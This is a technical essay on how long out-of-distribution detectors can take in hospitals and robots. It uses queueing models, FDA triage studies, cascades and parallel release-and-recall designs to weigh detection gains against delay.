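Routine scans leave the most time for a detector to run in a hospital, because they can wait hours or days for a radiologist. *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up* gives waiting times for 260 patients whose CT scans, done for another reason, were reported to show a lung embolism. The median time from scan to report was 56 minutes for inpatients and about 99 hours for outpatients. A detector that takes 28 seconds would use less than 1% of the inpatient wait and less than 0.01% of the outpatient wait.

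These scans also show why it is hard to judge in advance how long a case can safely wait. The outpatients' reports described an urgent condition, but nobody knew this while the scans were waiting. A hospital can estimate how long a scan will wait, but it can't be sure the wait is harmless.

A routine scan may also need checking before its report is due. If the images are blurred, the operator needs to know before the patient leaves.

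### Why waits grow when a detector is busy

A detector can delay a scan for much longer than it takes to process that scan, because the scan may have to wait for the detector to finish earlier ones. The wait depends on how busy the detector is.

Suppose a detector takes *S* = 30 seconds per scan and runs on one processor. Scans arrive at random times at an average rate of λ, and the detector processes them in order of arrival. It is busy for a fraction ρ = λ*S* of the time. At 60 scans per hour, it is busy for an average of 30 minutes per hour, so ρ = 0.5.

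The mean wait *W* before the detector starts on a new scan has two parts:

1. The detector may be in the middle of another scan. The probability of this is ρ, and on average half of that scan's processing time remains, so this part is ρ*S*/2.
2. Other scans may already be in the queue. Their average number is λ*W*, the arrival rate times the mean wait, and each takes *S* seconds. This part is therefore λ*W* × *S* = ρ*W*.

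Adding the two gives *W* = ρ*S*/2 + ρ*W*, and solving for *W* gives

W = ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

At 60 scans per hour, the mean wait is 0.5 × 30 / (2 × 0.5) = 15 seconds. The table lists the mean wait for other arrival rates.

| Scans per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Mean wait plus processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10% | 1.7 s | 31.7 s |
| 60 | 50% | 15 s | 45 s |
| 90 | 75% | 45 s | 75 s |
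| 110 | 92% | 165 s | 195 s |
| 118 | 98% | 885 s | 915 s |
| 120 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Going from 60 to 110 scans per hour less than doubles the workload but makes the wait 11 times as long. At 120 scans per hour, the detector has no spare time to catch up after a random cluster of arrivals, so the queue keeps growing.

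For the same reason, a faster detector can remove most of the wait. If the detector took 15 seconds per scan instead of 30, the mean wait at 110 scans per hour would fall from 165 seconds to about 6. If it still took 30 seconds but a second processor handled a random half of the scans, the mean wait would be about 13 seconds.

The formula assumes that every scan takes equally long. If processing times vary, the mean wait is

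W = λV / (2(1 − ρ))

where *V* is the average of the squared processing times. This is a special case of a formula that Mastrianni and colleagues use for radiologists. Squaring gives long cases extra weight, because a scan is more likely to arrive during a long case than a short one and then has more time left to wait. Suppose 80% of scans take 10 seconds and 20% take 110 seconds. The mean is still 30 seconds, but *V* rises from 900 to 2,500, and the mean wait at 60 scans per hour rises from 15 seconds to 42. Slow cases therefore delay other patients' scans as well as their own.

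Waiting time also depends on how evenly scans arrive. A detector that takes a fixed 30 seconds per scan can process 120 scans per hour, and below that rate, scans arriving at regular intervals would not have to wait. But hospitals have busy and quiet periods. If 150 scans arrive in one hour, about 30 are still in the queue at the end of it, and the last one waits about 15 minutes, even if the daily average is well below 120 per hour.

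### The FDA's model of triage software

Scans also queue for radiologists, who take minutes per scan instead of seconds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has modelled how triage software affects this queue. This software looks for signs of one urgent disease and moves suspicious scans to the front.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) models a queue in which scans arrive at random and reading times vary around a mean. Without triage software, radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except when an emergency interrupts. With the software, they interrupt an ordinary scan whenever a flagged one arrives and return to it later. The model compares the mean wait with and without the software for patients who have the disease.

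One of the paper's examples has one radiologist who takes an average of 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. One patient in ten has the disease. The software flags 95% of these patients and, by mistake, 11% of the others. If there are no emergencies, the model works as follows:

1. Without the software, the mean wait is 40 minutes. The second queue formula gives this figure because, under the model's assumption about reading times, *V* is twice the square of the mean.
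2. The software flags 19.4% of all scans, made up of 9.5% with the disease and 9.9% without it. Flagged scans wait only for one another, which takes an average of 1.8 minutes.
3. Scans without a flag wait an average of 49 minutes, because every flagged scan goes ahead of them.
4. Of the patients with the disease, 95% wait 1.8 minutes and 5% wait 49 minutes. Their mean wait is 4.2 minutes, so the software saves them about 36 minutes on average.

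The other patients wait an average of four minutes longer. There are nine of them for every patient with the disease, so their extra waiting offsets the 36 minutes saved, and the total waiting time stays the same. Patients whose disease the software misses wait about nine minutes longer than they would without it.

A quiet clinic has little waiting time to redistribute. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the mean wait without the software is 4.3 minutes, and the same calculation gives a saving of 3.4 minutes. The paper's text instead gives savings of about 2 minutes for the quiet clinic and about an hour for the busy one. The second figure can't be right for these inputs, because it is longer than the 40-minute wait itself. A plot in the same paper shows a saving of 36 minutes for almost identical inputs.

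The model also predicts that the software saves less time with two radiologists than with one. More emergencies make little difference to the time saved, probably because they delay patients about equally with and without the software.

False positives reduce the time saved. If the software flagged 50% of the patients without the disease instead of 11%, the saving would fall from 36 to 29 minutes, and unflagged scans would wait 79 minutes instead of 49. If it flagged every scan, the order would be the same as without it, so nobody would save time. In an earlier FDA summary, *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory* (2021), Samuelson, Chen and colleagues likewise found that triage works best when it moves a small share of scans forward in a busy clinic.

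The patients who wait longer may also be urgent cases. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the model to several diseases. In one example, software looks for blocked brain arteries but not for bleeding under the skull, which other patients in the queue have. One radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 30 minutes per scan. Patients with a blocked artery save the most time when the software wrongly flags about 20% of scans, but patients with bleeding then wait up to 15 minutes longer. With more false positives, patients with a blocked artery save less time, and the delay for patients with bleeding grows to about 50 minutes.

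The delays are smaller if radiologists finish the scan they are reading before turning to a flagged one. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included the software for this extended model since May 2026. A hospital can enter its own arrival rates, reading times and number of radiologists.

### Predicted and actual report times

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared the model with real data. They analysed 11,252 chest scans done for suspected lung embolism at the University of Chicago before and after the hospital introduced triage software. For patients who had an embolism, they measured the mean time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

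| | Before | After | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The software saved time during working hours, but outside them the saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in workload explains this. The radiologists read many other types of exam besides these scans, and averaged about 6.2 minutes per exam. With three on duty, they could finish one exam every 2.1 minutes. During working hours, a new exam arrived every 2.2 minutes, so they were busy about 95% of the time. Outside working hours, one arrived every 3.2 minutes, and they were busy about 64% of the time.

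Small changes in staffing can therefore greatly change how much time triage saves. The predicted saving is close to zero with a fourth radiologist in working hours, but nearly an hour with one fewer radiologist at other times and a slightly different arrival rate. The researchers suggest that such differences explain why earlier studies of triage for lung embolism disagree. One found that triage shortened the time to report by 12 minutes, while another found a reduction of 7 minutes that was not statistically significant.

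In Chicago, false positives did little harm to other patients because the software examined only chest scans for embolism, a small part of the radiologists' work, and moved only about one in 200 of all their exams forward in the queue. When the researchers varied the threshold in the model so that the software flagged more scans, the predicted time saving rose, levelled off, and then fell as false positives went ahead of real embolisms.

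The agreement between prediction and observation is encouraging but not conclusive, because the hospital's records do not show how many radiologists were available at any moment. The radiologists on the research team said there were usually three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, the model would have predicted almost no time saved in working hours, and the observed saving of 22 minutes would have contradicted that prediction.

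The study also compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random. The later period ran from about the end of 2019 to April 2022, so the COVID-19 pandemic may also have affected report times. The researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the original scans because staff had entered completion times that were later than the report times.

### What carries over to out-of-distribution detectors

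Queueing theory applies to any software that adds work or changes the order in which it is done, including OOD detectors. The same delay or false-alarm rate therefore does far more harm in a department that is busy 95% of the time than in one that is busy 64% of the time. If flagged scans are read first, false alarms delay other patients, as they do with triage software.

The time savings from triage software do not necessarily apply to OOD detectors. Triage software brings forward patients who probably have an urgent disease, but the patients an OOD detector flags are not necessarily more urgent than others. The FDA model also leaves out the software's own computing time, which has to be added for a slow detector. In Chicago, with an exam every 2.2 minutes, a detector that checked every exam and took 30 seconds each time would add about 35 seconds per exam on average, including a mean wait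 of 4.5 seconds before the check began.

If a hospital uses both triage software and an OOD detector on the same scans, a false alarm from the detector can delay an urgent case. Suppose the hospital ignores the triage result for any scan that the detector flags as OOD and leaves the scan in its normal place in the queue. In the FDA example above, a patient with the disease whose scan was flagged would wait 49 minutes instead of 1.8. The hospital could avoid this by moving flagged scans to the front as well, but everyone else in the queue would then wait longer.

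OOD detectors can also create work, whereas the FDA model assumes that triage leaves reading times unchanged. Without the triage software, the same radiologist is busy 80% of the time and the mean wait is 40 minutes. If a detector raises false alarms on 5% of scans, and each one requires a second reading of 10 minutes, the radiologist is busy 84% of the time and the mean wait for each reading rises to 52.5 minutes. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the mean wait would be about 44 minutes. In a department this busy, the difference of three percentage points adds about eight minutes to the mean wait, or 16 times the running time of a detector that takes 30 seconds.

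## Ways to avoid delaying every case

A hospital can use a 30-second detector without making every patient wait 30 seconds. It can run the slow detector only on doubtful scans, replace it with a faster version, do part of the computation in advance, or release the diagnosis while the detector is still running.

### Passing only doubtful cases to a slow detector

A staged detector, also known as a cascade, begins with a fast detector that has two thresholds. It clears inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to a slower detector. If the stages take *t₁* and *t₂* and the first passes on a share *β* of inputs, the mean time is

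T = t₁ + βt₂

If the first stage takes 2 ms and passes 5% of scans to a second stage that takes 30 seconds, the mean time per scan is 0.002 + 0.05 × 30, or about 1.5 seconds. Of every 100 scans, 95 take 2 ms and five take just over 30 seconds. Those five are no faster than they would be with the second stage alone, so staging doesn't help if every result has to arrive within ten seconds.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the formula for the total processing in a cascade with any number of stages, weighting each stage's processing by the share of inputs that reach it. The paper's own cascade checks a language model's answers. Its first stage settled 57% of cases, and the whole cascade used 72% of the processing needed to run every check on every answer.

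Staging also shortens the queue for the slow detector. At 110 scans per hour, a 30-second detector that checks every scan has a mean wait of 165 seconds, as calculated earlier. If only 5% of those scans reach it, it handles 5.5 per hour and the mean wait falls to 0.7 seconds. Including the 30-second check, even a doubtful scan then takes about 31 seconds instead of 195.

These savings depend on *β* staying small. *CARE* (2026), a cascade for time series, relies on anomalies being rare so that a lightweight model can handle most samples. But if a hospital installs a new scanner, every scan may look doubtful. All 110 scans per hour would then go to the slow detector, and the wait would return to 165 seconds.

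The larger risk is that the first stage clears an OOD input, because the slow second stage then never checks it. If the first stage clears 10% of OOD inputs, the system catches at most 90%. If the second stage catches 95% of the rest, the system catches 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

If the fast detector clears images that score below 0.22 and flags those that score above 0.80, it settles five of the ten images from the first section correctly and passes on the other five. Raising the lower threshold to 0.28 settles one more image, but incorrectly, because the detector then clears the retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera, which is OOD.

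Near-OOD inputs are the most likely to be missed this way, and they are also the main reason to use a slow detector. In the head CT tests, only the diffusion detectors reliably identified scans with moderate noise. If a hospital used the 0.6-second transformer as a first stage and let it clear most normal scans, the transformer would probably clear most of these noisy scans too, so the diffusion detector would not check them.

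Many cascades use the small model's confidence to decide which inputs to pass to the second stage. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines one that accepts the small model's answer if its highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold. The paper calls it an open question whether this works on corrupted inputs. We already have reason to doubt that it works on images of the wrong type, since a chest X-ray that a retinal model labels "referable" with 95% probability would never reach the second stage.

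In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by using a first stage that can reject images but never accept them. They study networks trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help such a network tell diseases apart, and they prove that under idealised conditions training discards this information. Their first stage therefore uses DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on many kinds of image. It rejects an image if its distance to the 50th-nearest training image exceeds a limit that 99% of the training images fall within. All other images go to a second detector, which uses the specialised network's features.

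The second stage is needed because general-purpose features work well only on far-OOD images. A nearest-neighbour detector using only these features had an FPR95 of 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain.

This design can improve detection, but it saves almost no time, because about 99% of familiar images go through both stages and most images a clinic receives are familiar. To save much time, the first stage has to clear some images without sending them to the second, and it will sometimes clear the wrong ones. A hospital concerned only with far-OOD images may not need a second stage. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that telling retinal photographs from other images may be fairly easy, and both of its fast methods did so perfectly.

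### Stopping partway through the network

A detector can also be split into stages within a single network. *MOOD* (Lin, Dutta Roy and Li, 2021) added four early exits to an image classifier, each with its own classifier and energy score. An image that leaves at the first exit skips the rest of the network.

MOOD chooses an exit before it runs the network, based on how much the image file shrinks under lossless compression. Simple images, which need few bits, use an early exit, and more detailed images use a deeper one. Energy scores from different exits are not directly comparable, so MOOD subtracts the average score of familiar images at each exit, which lets it use one threshold for all five exits.

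With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, MOOD needed 22% less computation on average across ten sets of OOD images, and 71% less on the simplest set. Its AUROC was 85.1%, compared with 84.5% when every image went through the whole network. When the researchers replaced MOOD's rule for choosing the exit with one that flagged an image as soon as any exit scored it as OOD, the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 57% to 66%.

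The saving is modest in absolute terms because MOOD only shortens a forward pass. A 22% reduction would cut a 20 ms pass by about 4 ms. Lin and colleagues counted operations instead of measuring time, and their images were only 32 × 32 pixels. File size is also a crude guide to difficulty in medicine, where a retinal photograph from an unfamiliar camera may compress about as well as one from a familiar camera.

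### Fast and slow monitors in robots

A robot has to do something while the slow stage runs. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called AESOP that plans for this delay.

AESOP's fast stage turns the camera image into a short description of the scene and compares it with descriptions from normal operation. This took about 53 ms on a drone's onboard computer. If the scene looks unusual, a large language model decides whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. That took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. The simulated drone, flying at 2.5 metres per second, would travel 47 metres in 18.9 seconds.

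While the drone waits for the language model to choose a fallback, such as a car park or a field, it follows a path from which it can still reach every option. It usually slows down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time. It succeeded in 23% of scenarios with a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay, and in 15% with one that started planning only after the danger was known.

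The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within a limit set in advance. The simulation assumed a limit of 1.5 seconds, which is less than either model's average in the hardware test. The limit can be longer, but the drone must then keep its options available for longer, which restricts how fast it can fly.

Like other systems whose first stage can clear inputs, AESOP also misses any anomaly that its first stage misses. In a simulated driving test with correct descriptions of the scene, the small language model used on the drone caught 69% of anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate. A larger model caught 95% at the same false-alarm rate but took 0.32 seconds per scene instead of 0.028. Using the larger model would therefore raise the maximum share of anomalies the whole system could catch by 26 percentage points.

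More recent robots also split ordinary tasks between a fast model and a slow one. In *Critic in the Loop* (2026), a monitor calls the slow reasoning model only when the robot finishes a subtask, fails or stops making progress. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) trains the fast model on the slow one's interventions until the fast model can work alone. This reduces the share of cases that need the slow model, but a fast model working alone cannot pass unfamiliar cases to it.

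### Making the slow detector cheaper

A detector can sometimes skip most of its computation without losing accuracy. The diffusion detectors described earlier spend almost all their time reconstructing the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) presents a diffusion method that skips this step.

Their detector adds noise in five steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the direction of the noise, *εₜ*, and the detector also calculates how quickly this estimate is changing, *εₜ′*. The score combines the two:

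s(x) = ‖ε₁ + … + ε₅‖ + ‖ε₁′ + … + ε₅′‖

Here ‖·‖ is the overall size of a set of numbers. An unfamiliar image should follow a different path towards pure noise, with an unusual direction or curvature. The detector therefore flags an image if its score is rare among familiar images.

Five steps require five network evaluations, which together took 55 ms on a powerful GPU. A reconstruction detector with 100 evaluations took 940 ms. The table compares their AUROC on six sets of medical images. Near-OOD images here show diseases or cell types missing from the training data, and far-OOD images come from the other datasets.

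| Familiar images | Near-OOD: 5 steps | Near-OOD: 100 steps | Far-OOD: 5 steps | Far-OOD: 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 89.6% | 84.2% | 95.6% | 86.0% |
| DermaMNIST | 77.3% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 66.0% |
| PathMNIST | 92.1% | 83.4% | 96.6% | 91.4% |
| TissueMNIST | 64.6% | 62.4% | 99.9% | 80.0% |
| Pneumonia | 86.8% | 82.6% | 100% | 72.8% |
| COVID-19 | 89.3% | 67.2% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

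The five-step detector is 17 times as fast as the slower one and has a higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons. Some other methods scored higher on particular tests. On TissueMNIST, an energy-based detector reached 83.4% on near-OOD images, and on the COVID-19 images, another diffusion method without reconstruction reached 87.7% on far-OOD images.

Performance also depends on the training data. The diffusion model behind these results, trained on one large set of medical images, reached 89.6% on near-OOD blood cells, while a version trained on everyday photographs reached only 59.7%.

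All the images were 128 × 128 pixels, and Abdi and colleagues leave 3D scans to future work, so it is unclear whether a five-step detector could replace the 12.7-second one for head CTs. A hospital considering a slow diffusion detector should still try fewer steps first, because the extra 95 evaluations did not improve the results in this study.

Engineers can also speed up an existing detector by shrinking its input or storing its numbers with fewer bits. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, used both methods on two detectors on small robot cars. One detector's response time fell by 37.5% and its AUROC by 3.5%. The other's response time fell by 51.2% and its AUROC by 0.7%.

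An average score can hide the kinds of unusual image that a detector misses after compression. When the researchers shrank the first detector's images to 26 × 26 pixels in colour, its AUROC was 82% for unusual brightness but 50% for rain, no better than chance. Using fewer bits did not always save time. On one car's GPU, 16-bit numbers were slower than 32-bit ones in most configurations, probably because converting them took time.

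In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to look for hazards in driving videos. The original program took about 25 seconds per frame. The researchers reduced this to about 0.5 seconds, which they attribute to compression and a more efficient calculation of the network's attention layers. But a version with ordinary 16-bit weights already took only 0.485 seconds, so compression can't have contributed much.

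| Version | Time | Hazards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.485 s | 51 of 66 | 84 of 180 |
| 8-bit | 0.787 s | 50 of 66 | 81 of 180 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.436 s | 7 of 66 | 18 of 180 |

The 4-bit version was 49 ms faster but missed 44 more hazards. On still photographs of damaged roads, the 4-bit format did slightly better than the 8-bit one, so testing on photographs alone would not have revealed the problem. Compression can change a detector enough that engineers need to test it again on the kind of input it will receive.

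### Doing part of the work earlier

Preparation shortens the wait only if it begins before the input arrives, which is sometimes possible for robots. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* describes FORTRESS, a system that prepares for emergencies while a drone is flying normally. One model takes 5.8 seconds to look for places to land, and another takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible hazards, such as people or high temperatures. Setting the thresholds for these hazards takes another 4 to 5 seconds.

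When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the drone already has this information. Checking a location against the hazards takes 0.011 seconds, and planning a route takes 1.28 seconds. The prepared check was also more accurate than asking a reasoning model at the time of the alarm. In three tests, its best version averaged 90% to 97% accuracy across safe and unsafe scenes, compared with 83% to 87% for the best reasoning model. However, the preparation can go out of date, for example if the drone has moved since it last looked for a roof.

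In medicine, the slow step often needs the patient's own scan. *Anatomically constrained liver CT anomaly detection using healthy priors with diffusion-based inpainting* (Joshi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds liver tumours by comparing the liver with a healthy version of itself. The system looks for disease rather than unsuitable images, but it raises the same question about timing.

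For each slice of the scan, a diffusion model first replaces the patient's liver with a healthy-looking one, which takes about 26 seconds. A small network then uses the original and altered slices to reconstruct a healthy liver, and the program marks where the original differs. This second step takes a median of 0.52 seconds, which the study reports as its inference time.

The patient's total wait is no shorter, because the 26-second step can't start until the scan is available. A scan with 40 slices of liver would take nearly 18 minutes on one GPU, although scoring takes only 21 seconds of that. The study's scoring figures are inconsistent, since 21 seconds for 40 slices is about 0.5 seconds per slice, but the study also gives a rate of 31 slices per minute, or 1.9 seconds per slice.

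Joshi and colleagues suggest running the preparation in the background in the hospital's image archive. If a radiologist opens the scan 40 minutes after it arrives, the results will be ready. The radiologist avoids a wait because of the 40-minute gap, not because the work is divided in two. A single program that took 26.5 seconds per slice would finish just as early.

The study also doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm by marking a tumour in a healthy liver, because all 1,000 test slices contained tumours. The AUROC of 86% describes only how well the system separates tumour from healthy tissue within a diseased liver.

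### Running the detector alongside the model or afterwards

If the detector and the diagnostic model run in parallel on separate processors, the total time is that of the slower one instead of the sum. For example, if a head-scan model takes 2 seconds and the diffusion detector takes 12.7, the total is 12.7 seconds instead of 14.7. When the detector is much slower than the model, this saves only a small share of the total time.

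A hospital saves more time if it doesn't hold the diagnosis back. It has two options:

- **Withhold the result.** Nobody sees a diagnosis until the detector has cleared it. Every patient's result arrives after 12.7 seconds, but no flagged diagnosis gets out.
- **Release and recall.** The diagnosis appears after 2 seconds, and the system withdraws it if the detector later raises a flag. Most patients don't wait for the detector, but an unreliable diagnosis can circulate for 10.7 seconds or longer.

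Whether a recall is good enough depends on what has happened in the meantime.

| When the recall arrives | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|
| Before anyone opens the result | Any use of the diagnosis |
| After a doctor reads it but before treatment | The treatment, if the doctor sees the recall in time |
| During a treatment that can stop | Further harm, such as more doses of a drug |
| After an irreversible step | The same mistake in later patients |

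A recall after 30 seconds would usually be early enough for a routine scan that a radiologist opens the next day, but far too late for the robot that guides a needle into the eye. At 1 mm per second, the needle would have moved 30 mm, which is more than the length of the eye.

Recalls also make false alarms more disruptive. If a hospital releases 1,000 results a day and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hospital will recall about 50 sound diagnoses a day. Some doctors will already have acted on those diagnoses, and after enough unnecessary recalls, they may stop taking recalls seriously. If the hospital withholds flagged results instead, the same 50 cases need a second look, but nobody has to reverse a decision.

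Runwal and colleagues propose running their hazard detector alongside a car's main controls once or twice per second. They consider half a second acceptable because the hazards it detects develop over seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in that time. If a hazard appears just after a check starts, the car may travel 28 metres before the next check ends. The researchers also warn that the detector must not be the only safety layer, since it misses nearly a quarter of hazards.

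A fast and a slow detector can also run in parallel and check for different problems. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a fast check for erratic movement with a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. The model needs video, so the time taken to record enough of it adds to the delay. When given only a single image, every version tested raised a false alarm on at least 93% of successful runs. Hardware cost is another drawback. *RAFAIL* (2026), which avoids using such a model while the robot is working, points out that running one continuously takes a great deal of computation.

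Factories can check products after they leave the production line, and finding a fault a minute late does no harm if the product is still in the factory. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a detector for logical faults, such as the wrong combination of screws in a bag. The improved version of the detector takes 71.8 seconds per image and averages an AUROC of 93%. On the bags of screws, two much faster detectors scored about 57%. *CASCADE* recommends the slow detector for inspection near the line, not for controlling the line.

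Hospitals could do the same overnight. In 12 hours, a detector that takes 30 seconds per scan can check 1,440 scans on one processor without delaying any results. If a scanner develops a fault in the morning, the check will come too late to protect that day's patients from a wrong diagnosis, but staff can reread those patients' scans the next day and stop using the scanner. Without the check, the fault might go unnoticed for months.

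## The argument for accepting a slower detector

Researchers have argued that a hospital can accept a slower detector if it catches more bad inputs, but usually in only a sentence or two. Zadorozhny and colleagues write in their 2021 guidelines for testing detectors on intensive-care records that the time for a single prediction is usually not a limiting factor, although tools that explain the prediction can slow it down considerably. Graham and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper on diffusion detectors that it may be acceptable to flag a medical image within minutes, whereas self-driving cars need an answer in real time. In their 2023 study of head CTs, they add that all their detectors take less than 30 seconds and are therefore feasible in a clinical setting. A team mostly from the carmaker Mercedes-Benz argues in an appendix to *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*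 that speed is not always critical in medicine.

These remarks concern very different delays. The KAN detector takes about 2 ms longer per image than the nearest-neighbour detector. Even the endoscopy system described earlier, with nearly 7 ms to spare per frame, could probably accommodate that, so the case for the KAN detector hardly depends on how quickly clinicians need results. For head CTs, the delay is up to 28 seconds, and whether that is acceptable depends heavily on the clinical setting. None of the four papers compares its delay with a specific clinical deadline.

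Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The slower detector catches more of the inputs that would cause harm in this setting.
2. Its verdict arrives before anyone acts on the model's output.
3. The added delay costs little.
4. The extra catches are worth more than the delay, the extra false alarms and the computing cost put together.

If all four premises are true, the hospital should use the slower detector. The third isn't strictly necessary, because a harmful delay could still be worthwhile if a miss were bad enough, but it is the one the published remarks rely on.

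### From benchmark gains to the hospital's data

The evidence for the first premise usually comes from benchmarks, and a gain on one dataset may not carry over to another. The KAN detector's results varied even between sets of everyday photographs, and different types of detector did best on the medical benchmarks than on ImageNet.

Zadorozhny and colleagues found that a slower detector did better on the intensive-care records. Their normalising flow, a network that estimates how probable a record is given the training data, took 78 ms per record, about 130 times as long as a simple autoencoder. On patients with COVID-19, the flow's AUROC was above 90%, while the autoencoder's was only above 70%. Extra time alone did not explain the gain, since a variational autoencoder took 137 ms and was also in the range above 70%. The flow did poorly on one group of patients in a version of the same hospital's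 records with more categorical measurements. That group contained only four patients, so the result means little by itself, but the researchers do expect flows to handle such measurements badly.

A hospital can answer this objection by testing the detectors on its own data, though waiting for real OOD inputs would take too long. Suppose the faster detector catches 90% of them and the slower one 94%. If 1 scan in 200 is OOD, then 5,000 scans contain about 25 OOD scans. The slower detector should catch one more of these, a difference that could easily be chance. Even over 30,000 scans, it should catch only about six more.

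The guidelines describe two quicker ways to get test cases. Most medical models are trained on data that excludes some patients, for example because of their age or treatment, and engineers can check whether the detector flags these patients. They can also remove everyone with a certain disease from the training data, retrain the detector, and see whether it flags the patients they left out. These tests still cover only groups that someone has thought of. The engineers should also check whether the diagnostic model gets these cases wrong, because flagging cases it gets right prevents no harm.

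### "Medicine" as a category

The second premise is about when somebody acts, and that varies widely within medicine. The robot that guides a needle in the eye produces a new group of signals every 14 ms, while some outpatients waited about 99 hours for a report on their CT scans. An engineer can't work out how long a detector may take from a statement that covers both.

The argument for accepting a slower detector holds if it is made for a particular output and the first action that depends on that output. For example, a single head scan may trigger an automatic alert to the stroke team within seconds and support a written report an hour later. A detector that takes 30 seconds would finish too late to check the alert before it goes out, but well in time to check the report.

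An explanation may need its own time limit, because it can take much longer to compute than the score. Zadorozhny and colleagues combined six detectors with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each measurement contributed to a score. The detectors took between 0.6 and 137 ms to score a patient, but the explanations took between 1.75 and 68 seconds. The normalising flow took 78 ms for the score and 24 seconds for the explanation. If a doctor has to know why the detector flagged a patient before deciding what to do, the relevant time is 24 seconds. Only flagged patients need an explanation, so if the detector flags 5% of patients, explanations add an average of 1.2 seconds per patient, although each flagged patient still waits 24 seconds.

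### Slack that several programs share

A delay does no harm if the program finishes before anyone needs its result, but a hospital may run several programs that all rely on the same spare time. Suppose a radiologist opens urgent scans 60 seconds after they arrive. An image-quality check takes 20 seconds, triage software takes 25, and an OOD detector takes 30. Each supplier can truthfully report that its program alone delays nobody. If the programs run one after another, they take 75 seconds and the radiologist waits 15 seconds.

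Removing any one of the three programs would eliminate the wait, so it makes little sense to blame a particular one. The hospital has to divide the 60 seconds among them, much as the designers of the endoscopy system divided up the time for each frame. If the programs can run in parallel on separate processors, all three finish within 30 seconds and the wait disappears. On a shared processor they would slow one another down, and the hospital would have to measure the total time again whenever it added a program.

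Slack can also shrink for reasons unrelated to software. If the department hires another radiologist and scans wait 20 seconds instead of 60, a detector that used to finish during the wait can now cause a delay.

### A faster detector that does as well

Even if a slower detector catches enough additional out-of-distribution inputs to justify the extra time, another detector may catch the same inputs faster. The published remarks compare a new method with the alternatives in the same paper, but a hospital should compare the method with the best faster detector available.

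The medical tests in the 2022 diffusion paper by Graham and colleagues show how much this can depend on the type of scan. They used six kinds of image, such as hand X-rays and head CTs. For each kind, they trained a detector on that kind alone and tested whether it could recognise the other five as OOD. The diffusion detector's fastest serious competitor was an autoencoder that combines its reconstruction error with a Mahalanobis distance, which requires only one reconstruction. These are the AUROCs for images of 128 × 128 pixels:

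| Familiar images | Autoencoder with Mahalanobis distance | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Breast MRI | 99.8% | 100% |
| Chest CT | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 99.2% | 100% |
| Hand X-ray | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Head CT | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Waiting for the diffusion detector gains almost six points on head CTs but nothing on abdominal and chest CTs. These are all far-OOD tests, so the gap could be quite different for near-OOD scans.

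Sometimes no faster detector does as well as a slow one, as with moderately noisy head CTs in the 2023 tests. A hospital can only establish this by looking for faster alternatives, including faster versions of the same detector. For example, the diffusion method did better with five steps than with 100.

### Weighing the extra catches against the costs

The fourth premise can be written as an inequality. The slower detector is worth using if

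π · ΔR · H > (1 − π) · ΔF · c + D + K

The left side is the average harm that the slower detector prevents per scan, and the right side is what it costs per scan. All harms and costs must be in the same unit. The table explains the symbols and gives invented values for a hospital considering a 30-second detector instead of one that takes 2 ms.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| π | Share of scans that are OOD | 1 in 200 |
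| ΔR | Increase in the share of OOD scans caught in time | 4 percentage points |
| H | Average harm from one missed OOD scan | To be determined |
| ΔF | Increase in the false-alarm rate | 1 percentage point |
| c | Cost of reviewing one false alarm | 10 minutes at $200 per hour, or $33 |
| D | Average harm from the added delay, per scan | 0, if all of it falls within slack |
| K | Added computing cost per scan | 30 seconds at $2 per hour, or 1.7 cents |

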